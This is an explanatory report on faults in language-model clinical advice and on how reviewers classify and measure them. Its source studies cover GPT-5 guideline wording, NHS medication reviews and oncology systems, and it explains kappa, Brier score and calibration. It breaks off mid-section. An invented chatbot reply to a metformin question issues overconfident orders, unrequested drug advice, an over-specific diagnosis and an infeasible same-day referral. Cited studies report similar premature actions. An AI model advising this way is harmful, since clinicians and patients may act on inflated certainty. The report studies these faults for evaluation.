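# How language-model advice to clinicians goes wrong: overconfidence, unrequested guidance and unrealistic recommendations

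## What is a language-model adviser, and when is its advice faulty?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice on preventing, diagnosing or treating a particular patient's illness. For decades, most of it ran on rules. A programmer, working with doctors and pharmacists, writes a condition and the message to show when it is met. For example, a rule might show a warning when a clinician orders metformin, a common diabetes drug, for a patient whose latest kidney test result is below a set limit. Such alerts can appear so often that clinicians learn to click past them, but they are predictable because their wording is written in advance and the same inputs always produce the same message.

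A large language model is instead trained on very large amounts of text and builds an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. A clinician can describe a patient in ordinary sentences and get back a paragraph of advice that nobody wrote or checked beforehand. A model used this way is a language-model adviser, whether it is a general chatbot or a tool inside the patient record. It can respond to questions that no rule-writer foresaw, but the firmness of each sentence, the choice of disease name and the number of extra suggestions can vary with every reply. Any of these can be wrong even when the medical facts are right.

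One in five American physicians routinely consult language models for a second opinion, according to earlier work cited in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The paper also gives a figure of two-thirds for physicians who use language models for any purpose. The lower figure is the better guide to how many seek advice, because the higher one partly reflects software that drafts visit notes and features bundled with record systems.

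### Three common set-ups

In the simplest arrangement, a clinician questions a chatbot, and the model has only what the clinician types. If the clinician leaves out the patient's other drugs or the distance to the nearest hospital, the model answers without that information. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*. In December 2025, they gave short invented cases to GPT-5 (version 5.2) through its ordinary web page and asked for the most appropriate management under current guidelines.

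A tool inside the patient record partly closes that gap. The software passes laboratory results, drug lists and past notes to the model, so it can compare today's result with last year's. The advice appears on the screen where the clinician orders tests and treatment. But the model also has far more text from which to pick the wrong item, and it may give advice the clinician didn't ask for.

The remaining set-up gives the language model the much narrower job of putting another model's prediction into words. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, Wang, Jian and Wu (2026) built such a system for pain after abdominal surgery. Statistical models trained on 197 patient records estimated each patient's risk of poor pain relief, a further calculation estimated how much each fact about the patient had contributed to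 that risk, and a language model turned the numbers into a readable explanation. For one 61-year-old woman, the predicted risk was 77.3%, mainly because her pain score had risen from 2 to 5 between the fourth and eighth hours. The researchers instructed the language model not to add diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal claims, and they checked its text against the figures by hand. These precautions leave less room for unrequested advice, though the researchers accept that checking by hand cannot catch everything.

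### How guidelines grade their advice

A reviewer needs a standard for how firm advice should be before calling it too firm. Many guideline panels provide one using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the strength of a recommendation (strong or weak) separately from the quality of the evidence (high to very low). A strong recommendation means that nearly everyone in the situation should get the treatment or test. A weak one, which some panels call conditional, means that sensible clinicians and patients might choose otherwise, because the evidence is limited or because patients differ in what they value. Maida and colleagues stress that weak recommendations are deliberately worded with caution to leave the decision to the clinician and patient.

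The current international kidney guideline rates both the strength of its recommendations and the evidence behind them. *Summary of recommendation statements and practice points* (2024), from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), marks strong recommendations with "we recommend" and a 1, and weak ones with "we suggest" and a 2. A letter from A to D grades the evidence. Kidney biopsy to find the cause of disease is a suggestion graded 2D, the weakest rating on both scales. Using a validated equation to estimate kidney function, instead of the raw laboratory value, is graded 1D, which means the recommendation is strong although the evidence is very weak. The two ratings are kept separate to allow for such pairings, odd as they look.

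The same document also contains "practice points", which are ungraded and often written as plain commands, such as "Do not assume chronicity". A command in a model's reply may therefore be a faithful copy of its source, and a reader can't tell whether it is from the verb alone.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A clinical officer, a clinician without a medical degree of the sort who runs many rural clinics in Africa, is treating a man with type 2 diabetes who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. His eGFR has come back at 38, and there is no earlier result to hand. The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, is an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres and adjusted for body size; laboratories flag anything under 60 as low. The clinician asks a chatbot whether the metformin dose suits an eGFR of 38. The reply reads:

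"Stop metformin immediately. Start empagliflozin 10 mg daily. This patient has stage 3b diabetic nephropathy and must see a nephrologist today."

The nearest nephrologist, or kidney specialist, is a day's drive away.

The question was an everyday one. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, wants an eGFR at least once a year for everybody on metformin, because poor kidney function raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It also had a short answer. Under the US drug label, Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2025), an eGFR below 30 rules the drug out, and starting it between 30 and 45 is inadvisable. For a patient already taking metformin whose eGFR drops below 45, the instruction is to weigh the benefit of continuing against the risk. On the dose itself, de Boer, Khunti and colleagues (2022), in *Diabetes Management in Chronic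 Kidney Disease*, a joint report by the American Diabetes Association and the kidney guideline body, advise a reduction to 1,000 mg a day when the eGFR is 30 to 44 in chronic kidney disease. This patient takes double that. A useful reply would have told the clinician to consider halving the dose and to repeat the test. (The figure could move: KDIGO put a revised diabetes guideline, with a new version of its drug-treatment chapter, out for public comment until April 13, 2026.)

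"Stop metformin immediately" is imperative wording, meaning advice phrased as an instruction rather than an option to weigh. Maida and colleagues call such language prescriptive. According to the label, clinicians should weigh whether to stop the drug, but the reply leaves out that step. Certainty inflation is the use of firm language for a weak or poorly supported recommendation. Stopping metformin needlessly can also harm patients. In January 2016 the Netherlands asked the EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, to re-examine the limits on metformin, partly because a large group of patients with moderate kidney failure might be going without its benefits. Sometimes, though, an order is right. If the man had shown signs of lactic acidosis, the label's instruction would have been to stop metformin immediately.

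Orders also matter because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Wu and colleagues warn that a model's errors are easier to miss when it is usually right.

The suggestion to start empagliflozin is unrequested advice, meaning guidance that goes beyond the question asked or the task set. Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine, and de Boer and colleagues recommend this class of drug for patients with type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and an eGFR of at least 20. But the clinician asked only about a dose, and the case for adding empagliflozin depends on a diagnosis nobody has made. SGLT2 inhibitors also lower the filtration rate at first, so starting one today would make the repeat test that the clinician needs harder to interpret.

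"Stage 3b diabetic nephropathy" is a terminology error, a category that covers medical words that are wrong, invented or over-specific, and abbreviations that a model has expanded wrongly. This phrase is over-specific. A reading of 38 falls in the 3b band, which runs from 30 to 44, but the stages describe chronic kidney disease, which has to last at least three months. KDIGO warns against assuming chronicity from a single abnormal result, since the cause may be a recent acute injury. "Diabetic nephropathy" also specifies a cause. Clinicians usually attribute chronic kidney disease in a diabetic patient to the diabetes when nothing points elsewhere, but they first have to establish that the patient has chronic kidney disease.

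The same-day specialist referral illustrates the last fault, an infeasible recommendation. This is advice that may be sound in principle but that the clinic cannot carry out with the staff, drugs, equipment, money or time it has. The referral is an imperfect example because it is poorly justified even in principle. The triggers for referral in the KDIGO guideline include an eGFR below 30 or a sustained fall of more than 20%, and a single reading of 38 is neither. A clearer example would be sound advice to repeat the blood test at a hospital laboratory, given to a clinic that has no access to one. Where laboratory access is limited, the guideline suggests portable testing devices (graded 2C), and it also lists video or telephone care as an option to consider.

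### Hallucination and omission

A hallucination is content that the model invented or that contradicts the record it was given. None of the faults above required the model to make anything up about the patient. The reply would have contained a hallucination if it had mentioned "last year's eGFR of 41" when no such test existed. A terminology error can also be a hallucination, as when the model uses a disease name that no medical dictionary contains. A reviewer could fairly argue that "diabetic nephropathy" comes close to being a hallucination, since nothing in the record supports it.

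Omission is the failure to include something the patient needs. The reply contains many orders but not the reduced dose the clinician asked about. It also lacks the repeat test, a urine test for albumin (a protein that leaks from damaged kidneys), and any question about whether the man is acutely ill. Omissions are harder to notice than bad orders and may do more damage. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors. Part of that share comes from the test's design, because a program that chose actions at random reached 63.9%. Even so, a reviewer who looks only for overbearing advice will miss many severely harmful errors.

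### Two senses of overconfidence

People call a model overconfident for two reasons, which have different remedies. One is that it overstates the probability that its answers are correct. A model is well calibrated if the probability it states matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident.

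A common score for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of cases, pᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that does not happen scores 0.81, while a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.36. Someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

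The pain-prediction study shows why this needs separate measurement. Among the ten statistical models that Wang and colleagues compared, naive Bayes was the best at ranking patients who would have poor pain relief above those who would not. Its Brier score was 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every patient. Logistic regression ranked patients almost as well and had a better score of 0.177. These were not language models, but the same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that gives a percentage with its diagnosis.

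The other sense, calibration of wording, is how well the firmness of the language matches the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. It applies even when the advice gives no percentage. A model might assign a 99% probability to the kidney guideline containing advice on biopsy, and be right, but still mislead by writing "perform a biopsy" where the panel wrote "we suggest" and graded the recommendation 2D. That wording conveys too much certainty about the biopsy, and better-calibrated percentages would not correct it.

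In the December 2025 test of GPT-5 by Maida and colleagues, the content matched the guideline in 54 of 59 replies, but the wording was appropriately firm in only 44.

Figures like these depend on how people judge a phrase. Many come from development studies, in which clinicians review a system's output while its makers are building, tuning or first trying it. Researchers usually check the judgements by measuring inter-rater agreement, the extent to which reviewers give the same rating beyond what chance would produce. They often report it as kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three reviewers of the GPT-5 replies reached a kappa of 0.912 on wording, which is very high, but they had clear definitions, a yes-or-no choice and the guideline's own grade in front of them.

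## How do clinicians rate and classify faulty advice?

Most clinicians who review a language model's advice have no graded guideline to check each sentence against. They decide for themselves what counts as a fault, and the results include a fault only if the review form has a place to record it.

One form that covers several of these faults comes from cancer nursing. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, nurses corrected model-written drafts for patients receiving immunotherapy for bladder cancer. Of 188 drafts, 34 (18.1%) lacked a statement of uncertainty or a reminder to interpret a result alongside the patient's condition, and 15 (8.0%) were too reassuring. Seven (3.7%) recommended treatment, although the model was only supposed to help with communication. Five (2.7%) read too much into a biomarker, a laboratory marker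 that helps doctors predict the course of a disease.

These counts correspond roughly to certainty inflation, unrequested advice and overreach on medical terms. Omissions were more common than overreach. 39 drafts gave too little advice on when to seek further care, and 26 left out warning signs. The drafts were written for patients, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a model oversteps when it answers a clinician. The danger of overconfidence in these drafts is also different, because they may reassure patients too much rather than instruct them too firmly.

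### How a review works

Researchers first choose which outputs to review, and that choice determines what the percentages mean. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, drew 300 patients from a pool of 200,000 in north-west England. One hundred met at least one of ten indicators of risky prescribing, and another hundred resembled them but met none. The last hundred also met none, but the model had flagged half of them for action. After the team removed records with data problems, 277 patients remained. This mix gave the reviewer many difficult cases, but the error rate in such a sample differs from the rate an ordinary practice would see.

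In a Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel rated a narrower sample of 1,000 outputs, all of which had accompanied red alerts. The tool showed these alerts when it classified something in a clinician's notes as wrong or harmful, so the ratings cover its most serious warnings and not its everyday comments.

The Kenyan panel used a five-point scale and rated 49.4% of the outputs definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4.0% neutral, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% unsafe. The top two categories total 91.8%, but "mostly safe" presumably includes advice with some fault that the reviewer could tolerate, and the rating does not identify the fault.

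Written definitions of each score help clinicians rate advice. In *Evaluating the Appropriateness, Consistency, and Readability of ChatGPT in Critical Care Recommendations*, two clinicians used a scale with such definitions to score answers from June 2023, after practising on three answers from outside the study. The lowest score was for answers that were grossly wrong, harmful or openly contrary to guidelines. The higher scores dealt with accuracy, completeness and fit with the guidelines. The scale has no obvious place for an answer that gets every fact right but expresses far too much certainty.

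A scale can also be too coarse to separate good models from bad ones. In *ClinicalMC*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test that follows hospital patients from admission to discharge, and asked experienced doctors to score 21 models on 50 English-language records. Every model scored 1.00 for safety, including Asclepius-Llama2-13B, which had scored zero in the main test at naming the examinations patients needed.

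Free-text comments can reveal specific problems that scores don't show. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), experts who reviewed health counselling written by a model were mostly content with its tone, giving it average scores between 3 and 4.12. Yet about a quarter of their 79 written comments raised concerns about tone and language, including complaints that the counselling was condescending, unsympathetic or too direct.

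Researchers then sort the comments into categories, which they may set in advance, develop as they read, or both. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, for instance, sorts specialists' remarks into factual, interpretation, reasoning and semantic errors. One output can belong in several categories, so the counts can add up to more than the number of outputs. The nurses' eight categories, for example, add up to 200 problems in 188 drafts.

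Reviewers disagree, so researchers need a rule for combining their ratings. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tested advice on who needs to be seen in person, used the clinicians' majority vote as the right answer. The critical-care researchers averaged their two reviewers' scores. Both methods lose information. An average of 3 can come from a 1 and a 5 or from two 3s, and a majority vote discards the minority view even when the minority has spotted a real danger. Some teams avoid the problem by using a single reviewer, but then they can't tell how much the results depend on that person.

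### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

Reviewers who call almost everything safe will agree most of the time, even if none of them reads the advice. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when a fixed number of reviewers sort each output into one of several categories. The calculation starts with one output and asks what share of the possible pairs of reviewers agree about it:

Pᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1))

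Here n is the number of reviewers, and nᵢⱼ is how many of them put output i in category j. The average of Pᵢ over all outputs is the observed agreement, P̄. The agreement expected by chance is

P̄ₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of all ratings that fell in category j. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

Suppose four clinicians each call four replies safe or unsafe. Four people make six pairs.

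| Reply | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | Pairs that agree | Pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |

The average, P̄, is 0.75. Half of the 16 ratings are "safe", so P̄ₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. In this example, a kappa of 0.5 means that one in four clinicians disagreed with the others on half of the replies.

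Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If reply C had three "safe" votes and reply D had four, the same share of pairs would agree, but 14 of the 16 ratings would be "safe". Chance agreement would therefore rise to 0.78, and kappa would drop to −0.14. This matters in safety reviews, where most outputs usually pass.

### Agreement on safety and tone

Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, measured agreement on six qualities. In March 2024, 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos, Nigeria, answered 15 questions that women had put to health coaches about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. Everyone answered twice, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT-3.5, for a total of 1,080 answers. After an orientation session, three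 physicians and a nurse rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved ChatGPT.

| Quality rated | Kappa, answers written with ChatGPT | Kappa, answers written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Completeness | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Fit with the local context | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Empathy | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The raters agreed more about how much they liked an answer than about whether it was safe. ChatGPT did not cause the lower agreement on safety, since that agreement was slightly lower still for answers written without it. Munnee and colleagues classify agreement values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

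The likelier reason for the lower agreement on safety is that raters have to guess how ill the woman might be and what she will do after reading the answer. Four experienced people can reasonably guess differently, so a count of "unsafe" outputs from one reviewer partly reflects that reviewer's caution. Fleiss' kappa could also account for part of the gap, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, and most safety scores were 4s and 5s. But the accuracy scores had the same medians and spread, and agreement on them reached 0.60 and 0.62.

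Reviewers can find it even harder to agree on tone. The experts in *COACH meets QUORUM* reached only 0.150 for tone and 0.272 for length on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and uses the same scale. Maida and colleagues reached their 0.912 for wording when they had a published grade to compare the wording with. Reviewers probably need a similar reference to count overconfident sentences reliably.

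### The NHS medication reviews

In the medication study by Normand and colleagues, one clinician used a detailed form to review a model's advice based on real patient records. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, received each patient's coded history, including diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but no free-text notes. It had to list any medication problems and propose what to do. The clinician, who had expertise in medication safety and no part in building the system, checked the output against the same records in October and November 2025.

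The form covered whether the model detected that something was wrong, whether it identified the right problems, and whether it proposed the right action. The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found problems, so the first question alone would have suggested that it missed nothing. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of those patients, and proposed the right action as well in only 71. It also correctly flagged no problems in another 59 patients, so its output was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%.

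The team then sorted 178 failures into five patterns, which they developed while reading the cases.

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in uncertainty | 51 | The model advised withholding methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller. Stopping could bring back a serious condition, and the right step was to ask a specialist. |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | A frail woman of 80 with heart failure had come off four heart drugs nine months earlier. The model advised restarting all four. |
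| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | A patient took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg to make up a dose that no single tablet provides. The model called this a duplication and advised stopping one. |
| Factual error | 25 | The model variously described a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, as an opioid, a calcium channel blocker and a product containing clopidogrel. |
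| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | The model advised stopping a contraceptive pill first and discussing an alternative afterwards. |

Only 25 of the 178 failures were errors of fact, which supports the idea that advice can go wrong even when its medical content is sound. But that count depends on how the failures were classified. In nine of the 51 "overconfidence" failures, the model overlooked a specific danger, such as a missing folic acid supplement for a patient on methotrexate. Another team might have classified these as omissions or gaps in knowledge.

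The other 42 were cases of premature action, in which the model recommended a change before gathering the information it needed. This is overconfidence in the choice of action. The study could not treat firm wording as a fault because the researchers had asked for it. Their instructions to the model rejected "Consider gastroprotection" as too vague and gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of good advice. The only failure that a clinician later rated as potentially severe was a recommendation to stop verapamil immediately in a patient taking it to control heart rate. A single case can't prove that the example caused the error, but Normand and colleagues accept that asking for decisive answers may have added to the overconfidence. They had asked for them so that the model wouldn't simply tell everyone to seek medical advice.

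Instructions did not always have this effect. The same text included a note that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug on purpose to reach a dose, but the model still flagged such pairs as mistakes.

The clinician judged the likely result of following each faulty recommendation without further checks, and expected no harm from 48.3% of them, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. The researchers point out that changes to long-term medicines have less potential for serious harm than emergency decisions.

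The clinician saw the model's answer before making a judgement, which probably made the system look better than it was. To estimate the effect, the team ran the model ten more times on each patient. It again flagged 96.4% of the originally flagged patients, but only 62.9% of the unflagged patients stayed unflagged. If seeing the answer had not influenced the clinician, their judgements should match a new run about as often as they matched the original. The expected agreement was 87.8%, but the clinician had agreed with the original run on 95.7% of patients. The 7.9-point gap is an estimate of how much seeing the answer increased the clinician's agreement with it.

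### Advice that follows the guideline and still looks wrong

The second-largest NHS pattern, a guideline applied without regard to the patient, also appeared in intensive care. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined the choice between two treatments for patients who struggle to breathe, high-flow oxygen through the nose and noninvasive ventilation, which supports breathing without a tube in the windpipe. A statistical model recommended one of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked that choice against the patient's notes and summaries of two professional guidelines, and gave its own recommendation with an explanation.

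Three critical-care physicians independently reviewed 20 cases. The researchers chose varied and challenging cases, including some in which the language model and the statistical model disagreed. For each case, the physicians recorded whether the recommendation followed the guidelines, whether the explanation contained errors or left out anything important, how likely and serious any harm would be, and whether they agreed with the advice.

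The language model's recommendation followed the guidelines in 19 cases (95%), but the physicians agreed with it overall in only 13 (65%). The reviewers said the model had missed reasons why noninvasive ventilation could be dangerous, such as vomiting blood, confusion or right-sided heart failure. The team had deliberately left many of these checks out of the model's instructions because clinicians have to make them at the bedside, and planned a separate checklist for that purpose. In several other cases either treatment was acceptable, so a physician could disagree with the model without the model being wrong.

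The 65% figure depends on how the researchers combined the physicians' opinions. Individually, the physicians agreed with the model in 17, 14 and 15 cases, each more than the joint result. Choosing difficult cases probably lowered all of these figures.

Reviewers found incorrect content in three explanations, all of it clinically significant, and important omissions in six. They also rated the harm for 11 cases with errors, at least two more than the incorrect content and omissions account for. In two of the 11, they thought the error could lead to severe harm or death.

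The language model labelled each recommendation with high, medium or low confidence, and some of the guideline advice it was working from was explicitly conditional. The form had no question about whether these labels were justified, so the reviewers could have recorded inflated certainty only as a comment.

*LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from online medical cases, has a category for advice that is correct in theory but wrong for the individual patient because the model applied a protocol too broadly or rigidly.

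### Cancer treatment and hospital care

An oncologist's review of breast cancer advice has the clearest category for overconfident statements. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) used 72 real cases from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, to test systems in which a language model can search the medical literature and divide a case among several copies of itself. One oncologist checked every claim in ten responses by gemini-3.5-flash in one of the best-performing set-ups. The review took 15 hours and 45 minutes and found 75 errors.

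Eight of the 75 (10.7%) were overconfident statements. A statement counts as overconfident if it sounds certain when the evidence is uncertain or when the case summary lacks the information needed to support it. The first kind is close to certainty inflation, and the second resembles the premature action in the NHS study, where the missing information was about the patient. All eight remained in the output even though the system included a separate fact-checking step.

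The largest group was 17 sound recommendations justified with wrong reasons. There were also 15 wrong recommendations, 12 missing recommendations, 12 citations of real documents that didn't support the claim, 5 incomplete justifications, 4 outdated claims and 2 invented references. Bad reasons and misused citations can also make advice look better supported than it is, so false certainty may not be limited to the eight statements with that label.

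Comparing the 10.7% with the NHS figure of 51 in 178 (28.7%) does not establish which system was less overconfident, because the NHS category covered hasty decisions and the oncologist's covered unjustified statements. Each result also depends mainly on one person's judgement.

Hou and colleagues sorted 200 errors from their hospital test, in Chinese and English, into five types:

- Redundant plans contain too many unnecessary tests and treatments.
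- Missed changes are small but important shifts in a patient's condition, such as a slight movement in a laboratory result, that the model fails to notice.
- Incorrect diagnoses come from missing medical knowledge or a misreading of the case.
- Incorrect reasoning means that the model's grounds for a diagnosis do not match the patient's actual condition.
- A final category holds everything else.

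These types suit a test that follows patients over several days, because a model can miss a change only if there is an earlier state to compare with. Redundant plans are similar to unrequested advice, but the model is supposed to propose examinations and treatments in this test, and the fault is proposing too many. If a clinician asks only about a dose and the model adds one sensible suggestion, that suggestion is unrequested but not redundant.

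### What each scheme can record

The table shows whether each of the five schemes has a named category for each fault. A reviewer might still record a fault marked "no" in a free-text comment, or under a general heading such as "incorrect recommendation" if the fault made the advice wrong.

| Scheme | Imperative or overconfident wording | Unrequested advice | Terminology error | Infeasible recommendation |
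|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* | Yes for missing uncertainty and false reassurance; no for commands | Yes, as treatment advice beyond the model's task | Partly, as errors in explaining pathology or biomarkers | No |
| Normand and colleagues | Partly, as premature action; the instructions required firm wording | No | No | Partly, as misunderstanding of how care works |
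| Lu and colleagues | No | No | Only as incorrect content | No |
| Almeida and colleagues | Yes for overconfident statements; no for commands | No | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues | No | Partly, as redundant plans | Only if the diagnosis is wrong | No |

None of the five has a category for commands, so the invented metformin reply could add to four or five different totals, depending on who reviewed it. Reviewers would probably record "Stop metformin immediately" as a premature action on the NHS form and as an overconfident statement or a wrong recommendation on the oncologist's. In the hospital test, they would most likely put it under "other". A reviewer using the oncologist's form might not notice the unrequested empagliflozin, because the drug is reasonable for many such patients.

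Existing classifications cover infeasible recommendations least well. The nearest NHS category concerns British prescribing habits and care pathways, not whether a clinic has the staff or equipment to do what the model recommends. *Sense and Sensitivity* separates harm, where a model wrongly recommends or withholds care, from "overburden", where it sends patients to a higher level of care than they need. Overburden describes unnecessary care, so it would not cover a referral that is medically justified but impossible, as could happen when the specialist is a day's drive away.

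A low count can mean that a fault is rare or that reviewers had nowhere to record it. This ambiguity is a particular risk with counts of hallucinations and factual errors, which are easier to define. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians who reviewed 1,469 Kenyan records found hallucinations in 3.4% of encounters and actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%.

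### Automated flags for risky language

The oncologist's method takes more than an hour and a half per case, which is too slow for checking thousands of replies. Another language model can do the judging instead. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of clinicians on chatbot replies about suicide risk, and they disagreed in 232 of 1,350 comparisons. The most common pair of conflicting verdicts, with 46 cases, was high potential for harm from GPT-4o and best practice from the clinician. In another 61 cases, the clinician saw a high potential for harm and GPT-4o gave a milder verdict.

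A simpler method looks for particular words. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, lists six categories of risk-bearing language, meaning phrases that could lead to harm if someone acted on them without good grounds:

- treatment directives, such as instructions to start, stop or increase a drug
- contraindications and prohibitions
- doses and schedules
- urgency cues, such as advice to go to an emergency room or to avoid medical care
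- names of high-alert drugs, such as insulin and anticoagulants
- overconfident assertions, which express certainty without supporting context

Each phrase on the list has a weight that Doshi set by hand, with more dangerous phrases weighing more. The score for a reply is

score = (sum of the weights of the phrases found) / (1 + log(1 + length))

Length is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Dividing by a logarithm stops long replies from scoring high just because they have room for more phrases.

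The metformin reply can be scored using invented weights. If "stop", "start" and "10 mg" weigh 2 each and "today" weighs 1, the sum is 7. For a reply of 30 tokens, using natural logarithms, the score is 7 / (1 + 3.43), or about 1.6. If the model added polite background until the reply reached 300 tokens, the score would drop to about 1.0, although the orders would be the same.

A flag like this indicates that someone should review the reply. It can't establish an error, because the program has no information about the patient. The program would flag "Stop metformin immediately" even for a man with lactic acidosis, who should stop taking it, and could also flag a command copied from a guideline. Doshi therefore treats each match as a sign of risk and does not claim that the advice is wrong.

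The absence of a flag doesn't prove that the advice is sound, either. If the model had replied that the current dose was fine, the program might have found nothing to count, even though the patient was taking twice the recommended amount.

Doshi's second measure estimates how closely the reply relates to the question by comparing their meanings numerically. A reply with many risky phrases and little connection to the question deserves the most attention. This could catch some unrequested advice, but mainly advice that is off topic. The empagliflozin suggestion would probably score as relevant, since the question was also about diabetes treatment.

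The first trial of the method used 200 invented patient questions and three small, old models from the FLAN-T5 family. The largest gave treatment directives in 31% of its replies and urgency cues in 33.5%. Scores rose substantially when the prompts invited advice on management, so models can be compared fairly only on the same prompts. No reply from any of the three models matched the category for overconfident assertions. The models may have made none, but a list of phrases is also a poor way to detect them, because whether a sentence is too certain depends on the evidence behind it.

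## Why does advice sound more certain than the evidence?

In their December 2025 test of GPT-5, Maida and colleagues compared the wording of each reply with the grades that a guideline panel had given the recommendation behind it.

### The colorectal guideline study

The researchers turned each of the 59 recommendations in four guidelines from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy into an invented case, which they gave to GPT-5. Of the recommendations, 29 concerned removing polyps, 15 concerned Lynch syndrome (an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer) and other family risks, and 15 concerned follow-up after doctors had removed a polyp or cancer.

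Three specialists judged each reply on two yes-or-no questions, and the majority decided each answer. The first question was whether the content agreed with the guideline. The second was whether the firmness of the wording suited both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. A reply failed on wording if, for example, it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation.

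| Recommendations | Content matched | Wording matched |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |
| Strong (44) | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| Weak (15) | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence (41) | 38 (92.7%) | 37 (90.2%) |
| Low-quality evidence (18) | 16 (88.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |
| Strong, with high- or moderate-quality evidence (34) | 32 (94.1%) | 31 (91.2%) |
| Weak, or with low-quality evidence, or both (25) | 22 (88.0%) | 13 (52.0%) |

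GPT-5 reproduced the content of weak recommendations as reliably as that of strong ones, but its wording matched the strength of the recommendation for only a third of the weak ones. A reviewer who checked only the facts would have passed 14 of the 15 replies about weak recommendations.

The overall count for wording is 44, but the rows for strong and weak recommendations add up to 43, and the two rows for evidence quality add up to 45. The last two rows do add up to 44. If those two rows are right, and each of the other pairs contains one count that is off by one, the table implies a breakdown that the paper doesn't give. At most one of the eight replies about weak, poorly supported recommendations had suitable wording, compared with five or six of the seven about weak recommendations with better evidence. These groups are tiny, but the difference suggests that GPT-5 went wrong mainly where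 the recommendation was weak and the evidence was poor.

The researchers then resubmitted all 59 cases with a longer prompt that included instructions to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word the reply accordingly. Suitable wording rose to 56 of 59 replies (94.9%), a much larger increase than chance would explain. Content matched in 57 replies, three more than before, which could be due to chance. The new prompt did not supply the grades, so GPT-5 must have been able to retrieve or guess them well enough to adjust its language, which it often did not do with the ordinary prompt.

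The reviewers needed the correct grades to make the comparison, but knowing that a recommendation was weak may have made them quicker to judge "should" as too strong. The longer prompt also came close to telling the model how the reviewers would mark it. The researchers ran each prompt only once per case, so another run could give somewhat different figures. The cases were also written to fit the recommendations neatly, but a clinician's own question might match no single recommendation, which would make the right degree of firmness harder to determine.

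### Expected calibration error

Most tests of overconfidence compare the percentage confidence a model gives for its answers with how many of them match an answer key, because this is easier than having a panel of experts rate how certain the wording sounds. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. Within each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

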